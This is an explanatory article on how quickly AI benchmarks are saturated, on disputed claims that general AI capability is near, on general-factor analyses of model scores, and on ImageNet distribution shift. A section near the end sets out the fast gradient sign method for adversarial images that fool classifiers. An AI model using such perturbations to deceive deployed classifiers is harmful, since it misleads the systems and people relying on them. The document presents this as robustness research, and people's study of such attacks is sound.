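|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | telephone speech | 1990s | parity claimed in 2016, disputed | about 20 years |
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 1998 | near-human error in 2012 | about 14 years |
| ImageNet | objects in photographs | 2010 | Karpathy's score beaten in 2015; fairer scoring gives about 2020 | 5 or 10 years |
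| GLUE | short language exercises | 2018 | human baseline passed | about 1 year |
| SuperGLUE | harder language exercises | August 2019 | human baseline passed in early 2021 | about 1½ years |
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 2020 | estimated expert score passed in December 2023 | about 3 years |
| SWE-bench Verified | software repairs | August 2024 | OpenAI gave it up as faulty in February 2026 | 1½ years |
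| Humanity's Last Exam | very hard expert questions | early 2025 | still in use; scores up 30 points in one year | over 1 year so far |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research-level mathematics | July 2025 | declared saturated in September 2026 | 14 months |

The events in the fourth column are of different kinds, and some are firmer than others. For MNIST, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber reported an error of 0.23% in 2012, close to the usual figure of about 0.2% for people. For MMLU, Google reported that its Gemini Ultra model scored 90.0%, slightly above the 89.8% that the test's makers had estimated for experts. SWE-bench Verified has no human baseline.

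GLUE's makers wrote in 2018 that solving it was beyond the methods of the day, but it was saturated within a year. Its replacement, SuperGLUE, lasted longer. According to The Decoder's *Are we running out of AI benchmarks?*, researchers presented SuperGLUE in August 2019, and systems from Google and Microsoft passed the human score in early 2021, about a year and a half later. These dates contradict both the article's own description of the interval as "less than a year" and Contextual AI's claim that SuperGLUE was saturated even faster than GLUE.

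Scores have risen fastest on FrontierMath Tier 4. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that the best score was about 5% when the benchmark launched in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of problems, and Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the test, declared the benchmark saturated.

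### Tests that have not fallen yet

A list of beaten benchmarks makes recent ones look short-lived, because a recent benchmark can only be on the list if it was beaten quickly. If benchmarks had always lasted 2, 10 or 20 years, in equal numbers, all those launched in 1998 would have been beaten by 2023, after an average of nearly 11 years. Of those launched in 2018, only the two-year benchmarks would have been beaten by 2023, so their average lifetime on the list would be 2 years. A chart of the list drawn in 2023 would show lifetimes falling about fivefold, even though they had not changed.

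This objection applies to Kiela's chart and to the table above, except for the row for Humanity's Last Exam. The remedy is to start with a broad set of benchmarks, including those that nobody has beaten, and measure what share is used up. Two studies have come close to doing this.

Akhtar and colleagues began with 61 reports of test results that large developers such as OpenAI, Google and Alibaba published between 2022 and 2025. They kept the benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and added others to fill gaps, for instance in languages other than English. Of the resulting 60 benchmarks, 29 had a high or very high saturation index, meaning the top five models' scores were too close to rank them with confidence. The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old.

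The difference between young and old tests could be due to chance, as Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge. Even if all 60 benchmarks had been split evenly between these two age groups, the standard error of the difference would have been about 13 points, which is larger than the observed difference of 11.6. Their sample may also understate the effect of age. Developers tend to stop reporting a test once it no longer makes their model look good, so some of the most saturated old tests probably never entered the study.

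The 42.9% suggests that more than two in five new tests are used up within two years, but it doesn't establish that tests are being used up faster than before. The study covers a single point in time and doesn't report how saturated the older tests were when they were two years old, so the two generations can't be compared. Scores can also bunch because the companies' models have become alike. Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026 four companies were within 25 points of one another on Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. On its rating scale, which resembles that of chess, the 22 points between the first and fourth companies mean that the leader's answers would win only about 53% of the votes. When rivals are that close, their scores will bunch on many tests, whatever the tests' age or difficulty.

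Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that keeping test questions secret does not prevent saturation, but only four of their benchmarks were private. Even if secrecy halved the risk, the expected number of saturated tests among those four would fall only from about two to about one, which no statistical test could distinguish from chance. They also find that larger tests are less saturated, but this is partly because their index counts the same gap between two models as more meaningful when a test has more questions.

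Tests written by experts seemed to resist saturation better than other tests of the same age. Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example, but the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on the first version.

All 60 benchmarks consist of text, so the study doesn't cover vision or hearing. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022), an older and much larger survey, covers 3,765 benchmarks, 2,447 of them in computer vision and the rest in language. The team collected the results from Papers With Code, a website where researchers recorded test scores. Most of the benchmarks had attracted little interest, and only about half had results from three or more dates. The team had enough data to plot how the record score changed over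 time for 654 of them. Some benchmarks use several measures, so this produced 1,079 curves, which a clustering program sorted by shape.

| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% | ImageNet |
| Early rise, then little change | 378 | 35% | UCF101 (actions in video clips) |
| Long stall, then a jump | 241 | 22% | PROTEINS (classifying proteins) |

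So about a third of the curves had flattened. The final figures don't support The Decoder's report, based on an early version of the study with 1,688 benchmarks, that a majority quickly reached stagnation or saturation. Ott and colleagues also could not tell whether a flat curve meant saturation, stagnation or a loss of interest among researchers, because they had no ceiling to compare results with and used the best result so far instead. Progress sometimes resumed, with 22% of the curves jumping after a long stall.

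Papers With Code was also incomplete. The team checked a sample of 365 papers and found 14 with record results. From this they estimated that the site held about a third of all records, though an estimate based on 14 papers is rough.

Ott and colleagues report that early flattening had become more common in the years just before their study. The evidence for vision is mixed, however, because researchers were still setting records on image-classification tests well into 2021, eight years after work on them took off.

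### Why a hard test can fall quickly

MNIST and Switchboard are collections of things people do anyway, such as writing digits and talking on the telephone. Many recent tests consist of questions selected because current models fail them. The University of Sydney (2026) describes this process for Humanity's Last Exam, whose 2,500 questions came from nearly 1,000 experts. The organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. This produces a test just too hard for the models of its day, where the next generation has the most room to improve.

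This kind of selection also raises later scores somewhat, even if models don't improve. Suppose a model has an even chance of getting each of 1,000 questions right. It fails about 500, and the organisers keep those. If the same model takes the new test, it will get about 250 right, so its score rises from 0% to 50% though it has learned nothing. The effect on Humanity's Last Exam must be smaller, because a model's chances on very hard questions are much lower than even, and testing several models removes more of the questions that one model failed by chance. The whole effect would also appear the first time anyone repeated the test. It could explain an early gain of a few points more easily than a gain of 30.

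Faulty questions also make benchmark scores harder to interpret. Stanford HAI states that the share of invalid questions on widely used tests ranges from 2% to 42%, with the highest figure for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The 42% figure appears to come from a study that measured something other than invalid questions. If it were correct, high scores on GSM8K would mean very little.

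Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, looked for questions on which models behave oddly. A model that gets one question right usually does well on the others, so if strong models fail a question that weak models pass, the question or its answer key may be wrong. The team ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by how oddly models behaved on them and had experts check the 50 most suspicious in each. The percentages are the share of those 50 that turned out to be invalid, so they measure how well the detector works and can't be read as the error rate of the whole test. The number 42 may also come from misreading a count as a percentage, since the highest share in the paper is 84%, or 42 questions out of 50.

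Better estimates for GSM8K are much lower. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier audit that found about 5% of its questions invalid, though the labels they took from that audit mark 88 of 997, or 9%. They also had the first 100 questions checked and judged about 30 invalid, but for more than nine in ten of those, the fault was in the automatic marking. In one problem, the program accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". Even so, small error rates matter once scores are high. After the earlier audit removed the bad questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-last place to second.

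Errors like these make a test last longer, because models lose marks for right answers and reach the human baseline later than they should, while leaked answers make it run out sooner. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in 2024 as a hand-checked selection of 500 tasks from an older test, had both problems. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (82 tasks, or 16% of the whole test) rejected correct repairs. An honest and flawless programmer might therefore score as little as 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a high score could reflect memory as well as skill. In February 2026 the company said the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability.

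FrontierMath had errors too. In June 2026 Epoch AI issued a new version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The scores of 5% and 97.6% therefore come from different sets of problems, but the correction can't account for most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original 50 problems were faulty and the best model of July 2025 had solved all of those without getting credit, its true score would have been about 47%, roughly half what the best model scored fourteen months later.

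Teams also concentrate on a few famous tests, as they did on ImageNet after AlexNet's win. In Ott and colleagues' data, the most popular 5% of vision datasets appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. More effort does shorten a test's life, so a test can be saturated sooner when ten times as many people work on it, even if nobody's methods improve any faster. There is little evidence on how much this matters. Akhtar and colleagues found no significant link between a benchmark's citations and its saturation after adjusting for its age, but citations are a weak measure of how hard engineers try to raise a score.

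### Harder tests, similar lifetimes

Even after all these corrections, GLUE still contrasts with the tests of the 1990s. Experts built it to be hard and expected it to last, but models passed the human baseline within about a year. Selecting short-lived tests can make GLUE seem more typical than it was, but it doesn't change how long GLUE lasted. SuperGLUE and FrontierMath Tier 4 then lasted less than two years each, although they were also designed to be hard.

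The evidence that benchmark lifetimes are still getting shorter is weaker. Stanford HAI was already calling for new tests in April 2023, and in 2026 it warned that evaluations meant to last for years were saturated in months. Yet GLUE, launched in 2018, lasted about as long as FrontierMath Tier 4, launched in 2025, and MMLU, launched between them, lasted three years. Contextual AI found that progress on the newer tests in its chart was slightly slower than on GLUE and SuperGLUE. It attributed this to researchers writing much harder tests and starting to test models with few or no worked examples.

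Benchmark questions have become much harder since 2018. One task in GLUE is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which most adults can do. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems that hardly anyone can solve. If much harder tests last no longer than easy ones did, machines have advanced further in each test's lifetime than the lifetimes alone suggest. Nobody has a common scale of difficulty for measuring that advance, and what is hard for people isn't always hard for machines.

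This evidence comes almost entirely from language, mathematics and programming. Neither survey covers speech. The larger one's coverage of vision ends by 2022, and it still gives ImageNet, the most famous vision test, as an example of steady growth.

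## Why do some observers take these gains as a sign that general capability is near?

A used-up test shows that machines have caught up with people on that test. The argument that they will soon catch up on nearly everything has four premises:

1. Seeing and hearing were among the hardest things to get a machine to do.
2. Machines learned them from examples, by general methods, and not from rules that engineers wrote for each task.
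3. The same methods then reached human scores in language, mathematics and computer use.
4. Once machines were as good as a beginner, they needed only a few years to become as good as an expert.

Some observers conclude that machines should soon master the remaining tasks in the same way. The argument is attractive because it goes from a hard case to easier ones. If data and computing power were enough for vision, which evolution took hundreds of millions of years to build, it is hard to name a skill for which they won't be.

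### Who draws this conclusion, and who doesn't

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes his guess about when people will later say AGI was created: "I think it might be about this model." He also said "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. The Swiss newspaper Blick reports in *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne* that he based this view on breadth, arguing that one system now solves hard scientific problems and also does ordinary office work, using the same programs and screens as people.

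Brockman hedged heavily. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. According to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called it "a very poorly defined term" only days earlier. The Indian newspaper Business Standard points out that OpenAI's launch materials contain no formal claim to have reached AGI. It also reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that he thought AGI had effectively arrived. OpenAI and Nvidia both earn money from the belief that AI is advancing fast, which is a reason to examine their evidence rather than rely on their confidence alone.

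Forecasters tend to make more conditional claims. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a 2025 essay by Burnham, predicts that models will keep improving on a wide range of tasks as long as developers can afford to work on all of them.

Other people say only that measurement is failing. Russell Wald, executive director of Stanford HAI, said when he presented the AI Index in July 2025 that there were "very few task categories where human ability surpasses AI" and that AI was becoming harder to benchmark (printed in Fortune's *AI keeps getting more powerful*, 2025). He did not say that general capability was near. His "task categories" are those the Index has test results for, so the statement covers much less than everything people do. If the tests are failing, the case for AGI is also weaker, because most of the evidence for it is test scores.

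### Was perception the hardest problem?

The belief that perception is especially hard for computers goes back to the 1980s. Computers could already play checkers respectably and solve algebra problems, but they could not reliably tell a cup from a chair. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to give computers adult scores on intelligence tests but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He attributed this contrast, known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Natural selection has had a very long time to refine seeing and moving, so they feel effortless, whereas abstract thought is recent and probably not very well designed. On this account, older human skills should be harder to reproduce in machines.

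If Moravec was right, perception is the difficult part, and reasoning should follow easily once machines can see. The history since then fits this only loosely. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, long before any system did well on ImageNet, as Moravec would have expected. But machines could not do research-level mathematics, one of the most recent and abstract human skills, until about a decade after they passed Karpathy's score. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and does not predict which will be hard. Researchers do little work on tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hopeless for both, so the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other stand out.

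The benchmarks also tested something different from what Moravec had in mind. ImageNet included sorting terriers by breed, which no one-year-old can do. In the retest by Shankar and colleagues, the machine was strong on animals, where specialist knowledge matters most, while people did better on everyday objects such as cups. ImageNet didn't test mobility. The scores are good evidence that machines learned to classify photographs, but much weaker evidence that they can perceive as a small child does.

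The idea of AI-complete problems makes the argument look stronger. Researchers call a problem AI-complete if they believe that solving it would take general intelligence. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with the NP-complete problems of computer science, where a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. Erik Mueller wrote in his 1987 doctoral thesis that a solution to any AI-complete problem would solve the others too. For years, lists of such problems included computer vision and language understanding. If vision is AI-complete and machines have solved it, then they already have general capability.

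ResNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2015, could not hold a conversation or add two numbers. Either ImageNet tested a restricted version of vision, or vision was never AI-complete (solvable only by a machine with general intelligence). In both cases, a machine can reach a human score on ImageNet without general intelligence. Computer scientists can prove that a problem is NP-complete, but nobody has proved anything similar about vision, because nobody can state the whole problem precisely enough. People who called vision AI-complete were stating an expectation, and machines' success on narrower tests is some evidence against it.

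### General methods and quick crossings

The premise about learning is sound, since AlexNet's makers did replace hand-written measurements with learned ones. But only the method was general. An image classifier trained on 1,000 categories could recognise only those categories, and a new task required a new set of labelled examples. Epoch AI gives the similar example of AlphaGo, which was better than any person at Go but could do nothing else.

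Developers trained language models to predict the next word of ordinary web text, and the models then beat specialised systems at one language task after another. Many current models are multimodal, meaning they accept images, and often sound or video, as well as text. Astra can troubleshoot a fault visible on a computer screen, fill in a form and write software. A single model with that range is better evidence of generality than a set of separate systems that each hold a record on one task.

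These systems are all neural networks that learn by reducing an error or earning a reward, so their methods are broadly the same. But Burnham notes that developers also invest heavily in simulated work environments for particular industries, where models practise and earn rewards for success. If each trade needs its own environment, mastering one trade helps a model master the next only to the extent that the practice transfers.

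The premise that machines quickly cross the range of human skill rests on few cases, mainly ImageNet, and poker programs took much longer to go from average play to unbeatable. Even if the crossing were reliably quick, that would not be enough to predict when it will happen on a task where machines are still worse than beginners, because it starts only once they reach beginner level. In image classification, by AI Impacts' count, machines took several times as long to reach beginner level as to cross the human range.

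### Scores that rise together

The best statistical evidence for generality is that models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared model rankings across its benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for tests of the same kind, such as two math tests, and still 0.68 for tests of different kinds.

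Psychologists have known a similar pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman found that pupils who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He attributed this to a general factor, *g*. To look for such a factor, researchers often use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between test-takers. The share it captures depends on how strongly the tests correlate. If there are $K$ tests and every pair has the same correlation $r$, the share of the variance is

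$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an average correlation of 0.79 among 12 tests on a public leaderboard in July 2026. The first principal component captured 79.4% of the variance in scores. It would have captured only 8% if the tests were unrelated, and 81% if every pair had a correlation of 0.79.

Others have found a dominant factor in different data. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) has the largest sample. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers ten widely used tests, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* covers five. *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) covers perception tests in which models judge distances, point to objects or follow a route through a filmed room.

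| Study | Models | Tests | Variance captured by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 language-model tests | about 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 language-model tests | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 (some are one model at several settings) | 12 language-model tests | 79% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 language-model tests | 90% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | tests from 2023 on, some with images or video | about half |
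| Navasardyan and Davtyan | 51 | 12 visual and spatial tests | 55% |

In human test data the figure is typically 40% to 60%, so most of these values are high. The result for vision is especially useful because Zhu had to leave out the leaderboard's only test with images, which too few models had taken. Navasardyan and Davtyan also estimated each model's general ability from nine other benchmarks and found that it correlated at 0.95 with the main factor in the spatial tests. When they removed general ability from the scores, the average correlation between the spatial tests fell from 0.487 to 0.250, so general ability accounted for about half of the agreement between them.

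Part of the common factor arises because the models were released in different years. If children aged 6 to 16 all took the same tests in spelling, running and arithmetic, the older ones would do better on all three, and a strong common factor would appear even if the skills had nothing else in common. Release date has a similar effect on models' scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that the factor's share fell from 90% to 77% after an adjustment for release date. Zhu's adjustment reduced it from 74.5% to 59.6% of the variance that the tests have in common, though with so few models the drop could be due to chance. Because newer models really are better, the adjustment removes real progress as well as the misleading correlation. The factor remains after adjustment in both studies.

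A single factor still misses some real differences between models. Burnham found a weaker second component, on which models scored high if they were good at operating computers and poor at video and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Anthropic's Claude models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues describe the method behind Epoch AI's index, which gives each model one number for general capability, and acknowledge that no single number describes a model fully. Zhu tried to predict a model's score on tests of paid professional work and tool use from its other scores. The average of those other scores accounted for 77% of the variance and a set of three factors for 81%, a small gain that disappeared with some prediction methods.

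Newer models' scores may also be less closely correlated across tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that, on four tests, the first factor explained 92% of the variance among eight models from the year to March 2024 and 64% among models released after September 2024. But the later group had only four models, which can differ along at most three components, so the first would have explained at least a third of the variance whatever their scores. In a more recent example, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra did worse than its predecessor at customer service, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents, Live Science reports, although it set records elsewhere.

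### One ability or a great deal of work?

Burnham describes two possible worlds in which the scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so raising it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, developers must work on each ability separately, but they have the money to do so and customers want all of them. He takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics.

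In either world, machines could go on to pass human scores on one test after another. The two worlds would differ in how models do on unfamiliar tasks, which general capability includes by definition. In the deep world a model should do these tasks well without preparation, while in the contingent world it would often fail until somebody paid to train it on them. Burnham suggests giving models an unusual test that they could not have been trained on and checking whether general capability predicts the results. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model.

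The same dispute has long existed about people. A common factor summarises scores and need not be something in the head that causes them. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that such a factor can arise if each test draws on many small abilities and the tests share some of them. Language models also resemble one another because they learn from much the same internet text and their makers work towards the same famous benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac themselves leaned towards calling the factor achievement, meaning what a model has learned, rather than intelligence. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its 75% figure as a fault of the tests, many of which measure the same thing.

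### From the tests that fell to the tasks that remain

Suppose somebody drew 60 tasks at random from everything people do, and machines matched people on all of them. If machines failed at a share $u$ of all tasks, the chance of this result would be $(1-u)^{60}$, which drops below 5% once $u$ exceeds about 5%. The result would therefore give some confidence that machines could do at least 95% of human tasks.

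Nobody chooses benchmarks this way. A task is much more likely to become a benchmark if it can be done on a computer, takes little time and has an answer that graders agree on. Suppose 40% of human tasks meet these conditions and all 60 tests come from that group. The clean run then limits the failures within that 40%, but machines could still fail any number of the other 60%. The argument therefore depends on a fifth premise, which its proponents seldom state, that tasks without a benchmark are no harder for machines than tasks with one.

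The common factor can't establish this premise, because it describes only the tests that went into it. A task on which every model scores zero has no variance and drops out of the analysis, however important it is. The *ADELE technical blog*, which discusses AI evaluation, notes that psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that cover most of human intelligence, and that nobody has done the same for AI. The blog suggests this is one reason why one team found three factors in language models where Ilić and Gignac found one.

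The factor also ranks models only against other models, not people. Most people find the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI easy but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have done well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles. No single scale can rank people and models correctly on both tests, so a model can lead all others in general capability and still do worse than an ordinary person at a simple task.

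Machines have gained quickly even on tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, which consist of questions that earlier models got wrong. This strengthens the proponents' case, because progress on tasks picked for their difficulty is more impressive than progress on random ones. These gains support the prediction that machines will soon pass most tests of the kind people now write, but they are weaker evidence about work that takes months, depends on other people or happens away from a screen.

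### The charge of moving the line

Proponents reply that critics will always find another missing skill. Historians call this the AI effect, in which people stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is credited with the saying "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." People regarded chess as a mark of intellect until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, after which critics called the program brute force. Reading printed text and recognising speech also came to be seen as ordinary software.

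It is fair to accuse people of changing the standard if they named a test in advance as proof of general intelligence and dismissed it after a machine passed, though their inconsistency doesn't make the untested tasks any easier. The accusation doesn't apply to the ARC Prize Foundation, which said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not prove AGI and repeated this when Astra got one under a special set-up. Sometimes the standard should change. Before Deep Blue, it was reasonable to think that grandmaster chess required broad intelligence, and its success showed that it didn't.

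Developers have also changed what they mean by AGI. OpenAI's Charter, as Business Standard explains, defines it as systems that act largely on their own and do better than people at most economically valuable work. Researchers could in principle test this by comparing machines with workers across a representative set of jobs. Astra's published scores include 59.3% on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one of multi-step business workflows, but without human baselines these scores don't show whether it meets the definition. Brockman's "spiritual concept" of AGI is easier to satisfy because, as Blick remarks, nobody can refute AGI as long as it is a feeling.

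## Do high scores carry over to images outside the test?

High scores carry over only partly. When researchers tested ImageNet classifiers on new photographs of the same kinds of object, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points in one experiment and by more than 40 in another. But the models' ranking stayed mostly the same, and later models trained on far more varied pictures lost much less accuracy. There is a different reason to doubt the scores of current multimodal models, which can answer many questions about a picture without seeing it.

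### The same recipe, a lower score

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it receives later. For a classifier that learned what cars look like from photographs from the 2000s, a picture of a new car is a small shift and a drawing of a car is a large one. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid any shift and found that even a tiny one can reduce accuracy.

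The team built a second ImageNet test set by following the original instructions. They searched the same website, Flickr, for pictures from a similar period, and hired workers through the same online service to check whether each picture showed the intended object. They then drew 10,000 of the approved pictures and tested models spanning a decade on both sets. Every model did worse on the new pictures. The best model's top-1 accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet's fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress.

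A drop like this can have three causes, which the team separated as follows:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

$L$ is a model's error rate. $S$ and $S'$ are the old and new test sets, and $D$ and $D'$ are the much larger supplies of pictures that they represent. The last term is luck in drawing the new sample, which with 10,000 pictures amounts to about one point either way. The first term measures how far researchers have tuned their models to the old test pictures. Teams had spent years keeping whatever scored best on them, so the newest models should have lost the most. In fact they lost slightly less. Across all the models, the results fit a straight line:

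$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

Each point gained on the old pictures therefore corresponded to a gain of 1.1 points on the new ones. The remaining explanation is the middle term, a difference between the two pools the pictures were drawn from. Recht and colleagues could restore the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of the new pictures.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of that difference to how Recht's team had matched the two sets. The team had chosen new pictures whose labels workers approved at the same rate as the old ones. But only about ten workers judged each picture, so some doubtful pictures got a high approval rate by luck, and the Flickr pool contained more doubtful pictures than ImageNet did. Correcting for this left only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point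 drop unexplained.

Whatever made the new pictures harder affected machines much more than people. In the retest by Shankar and colleagues, people led the best model on the object categories by 4 points on the old pictures and 11 on the new ones.

### Odd angles, elephant skin and invisible changes

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, made the shift large on purpose. They paid people to photograph objects in their own homes at prescribed angles and in prescribed rooms, so a chair might lie on its side or a hammer on a bed. They collected 50,000 pictures in 313 categories, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. On the shared categories, classifiers scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. Some of that loss came from the other objects that many pictures contained. Ali Borji (2020) raised the scores considerably by cropping each picture to the target object, but a large gap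 remained.

Classifiers misidentify a chair on its side partly because they rely on shortcuts. Most chairs in ImageNet stand upright in a room, so a model that has learned the upright outline or the room usually gets them right. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019) tested one such shortcut, texture, by showing people and networks pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Among answers that named either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time, compared with 22% for ResNet-50, a 50-layer relative of the 2015 contest winner.

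In ordinary photographs, elephant skin appears on elephants, so a network that relies only on skin texture makes few errors, and training doesn't correct that reliance. The team then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a cue, and trained the same network on them. After this training, the network classified images by shape rather than texture 81% of the time. Its earlier reliance on texture had come mainly from the training pictures, since the design of the network was unchanged.

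Adversarial images exploit classifiers more directly. An attacker alters a picture so slightly that people notice nothing, yet the classifier changes its answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple recipe:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the picture as a list of colour values, $y$ is its correct label and $J$ is the classifier's error. The gradient, $\nabla_x J$, shows whether to raise or lower each value to increase the error. The method moves every value in that direction by the same small amount, $\varepsilon$. This changed GoogLeNet's answer for one picture from panda, with 58% confidence, to gibbon, with 99% confidence, although each value moved by only about the smallest step an ordinary image file can store.

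The attack works because the small changes add up. GoogLeNet takes about 150,000 values per picture as input, and each value has 255 steps between darkest and brightest. Moving every value one step in its most harmful direction adds up to as much change as moving about 590 values all the way from dark to bright. The effects of random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. Such images don't occur by chance, so they reveal little about accuracy on ordinary pictures, but they do show that a classifier can match people's scores and still respond to changes people can't see.

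### Why the order of the models matters

In the experiment by Recht and colleagues, nearly all the models kept their rank on the new pictures. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, defends benchmarks on the basis of this stability in an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, and in a book of the same title (2025). He accepts most of the usual complaints, including that researchers tune models to the tests and that scores mislead when people compare machines with humans. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him describing benchmarks as "the mistake that made machine learning". Under statistical theory, researchers should lock a test set away, but they put theirs online and used them thousands of times.

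Hardt attributes their success to the fact that rankings mostly stay the same from one dataset to the next, even though scores change. A team choosing between two designs only needs to know which is better, and a flawed test can show that. The best evidence comes from *ImageNot* (2024), which trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years from scratch on a dataset as large as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as possible, full of noisy pictures from the web. The designs finished in the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by about the same proportion.

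This defence doesn't extend to comparisons with people. The best model matched the best of the five people in Shankar's retest on the original photographs but fell behind on the new ones, even though the models' order barely changed. *ImageNot* itself warns against assuming that its result holds for scores as measures of ability. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) object to treating ImageNet as a measure of "visual understanding", because any dataset is finite and made for a particular purpose. They compare it to a museum in a children's book that claims to show everything in the world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They don't deny that benchmarks are useful, so they and Hardt disagree less than their tone suggests.

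Hardt also doubts that rankings are still stable for language models. Every ImageNet contestant could train on the same photographs, but today's developers train on different and largely unknown parts of the web. A weaker model may therefore rank higher because it was trained on more material like the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same training on a task before comparing them.

He also worries about rankings that combine many tasks, because adding weak models can change which model leads. Suppose a ranking uses average places across three tasks. Model A places 1st, 1st and 2nd, and model B places 2nd, 2nd and 1st, so A leads. Two weak models then join, finishing last on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A's third place drops from 2nd to 4th and B's places stay the same, so B now leads, although neither model has changed. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues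 that the choice of tasks can also favour some types of model over others, since one bad result can ruin an average.

### What more varied training changed

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the web instead of ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled photographs. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared it with a 101-layer ResNet that had the same ImageNet score.

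| Test | ResNet-101, trained on ImageNet | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| Recht's new ImageNet pictures | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches of ImageNet categories | 25.2% | 60.2% |

CLIP scored only 4 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, while the ResNet scored 44 points lower. The table also shows that the ranking argument has limits, since two models that tie on ImageNet can differ by 40 points on another test if they were trained on different pictures. When OpenAI's researchers adapted CLIP to ImageNet's photographs, its ImageNet score rose by 9 points, but its average accuracy on the shifted tests fell slightly.

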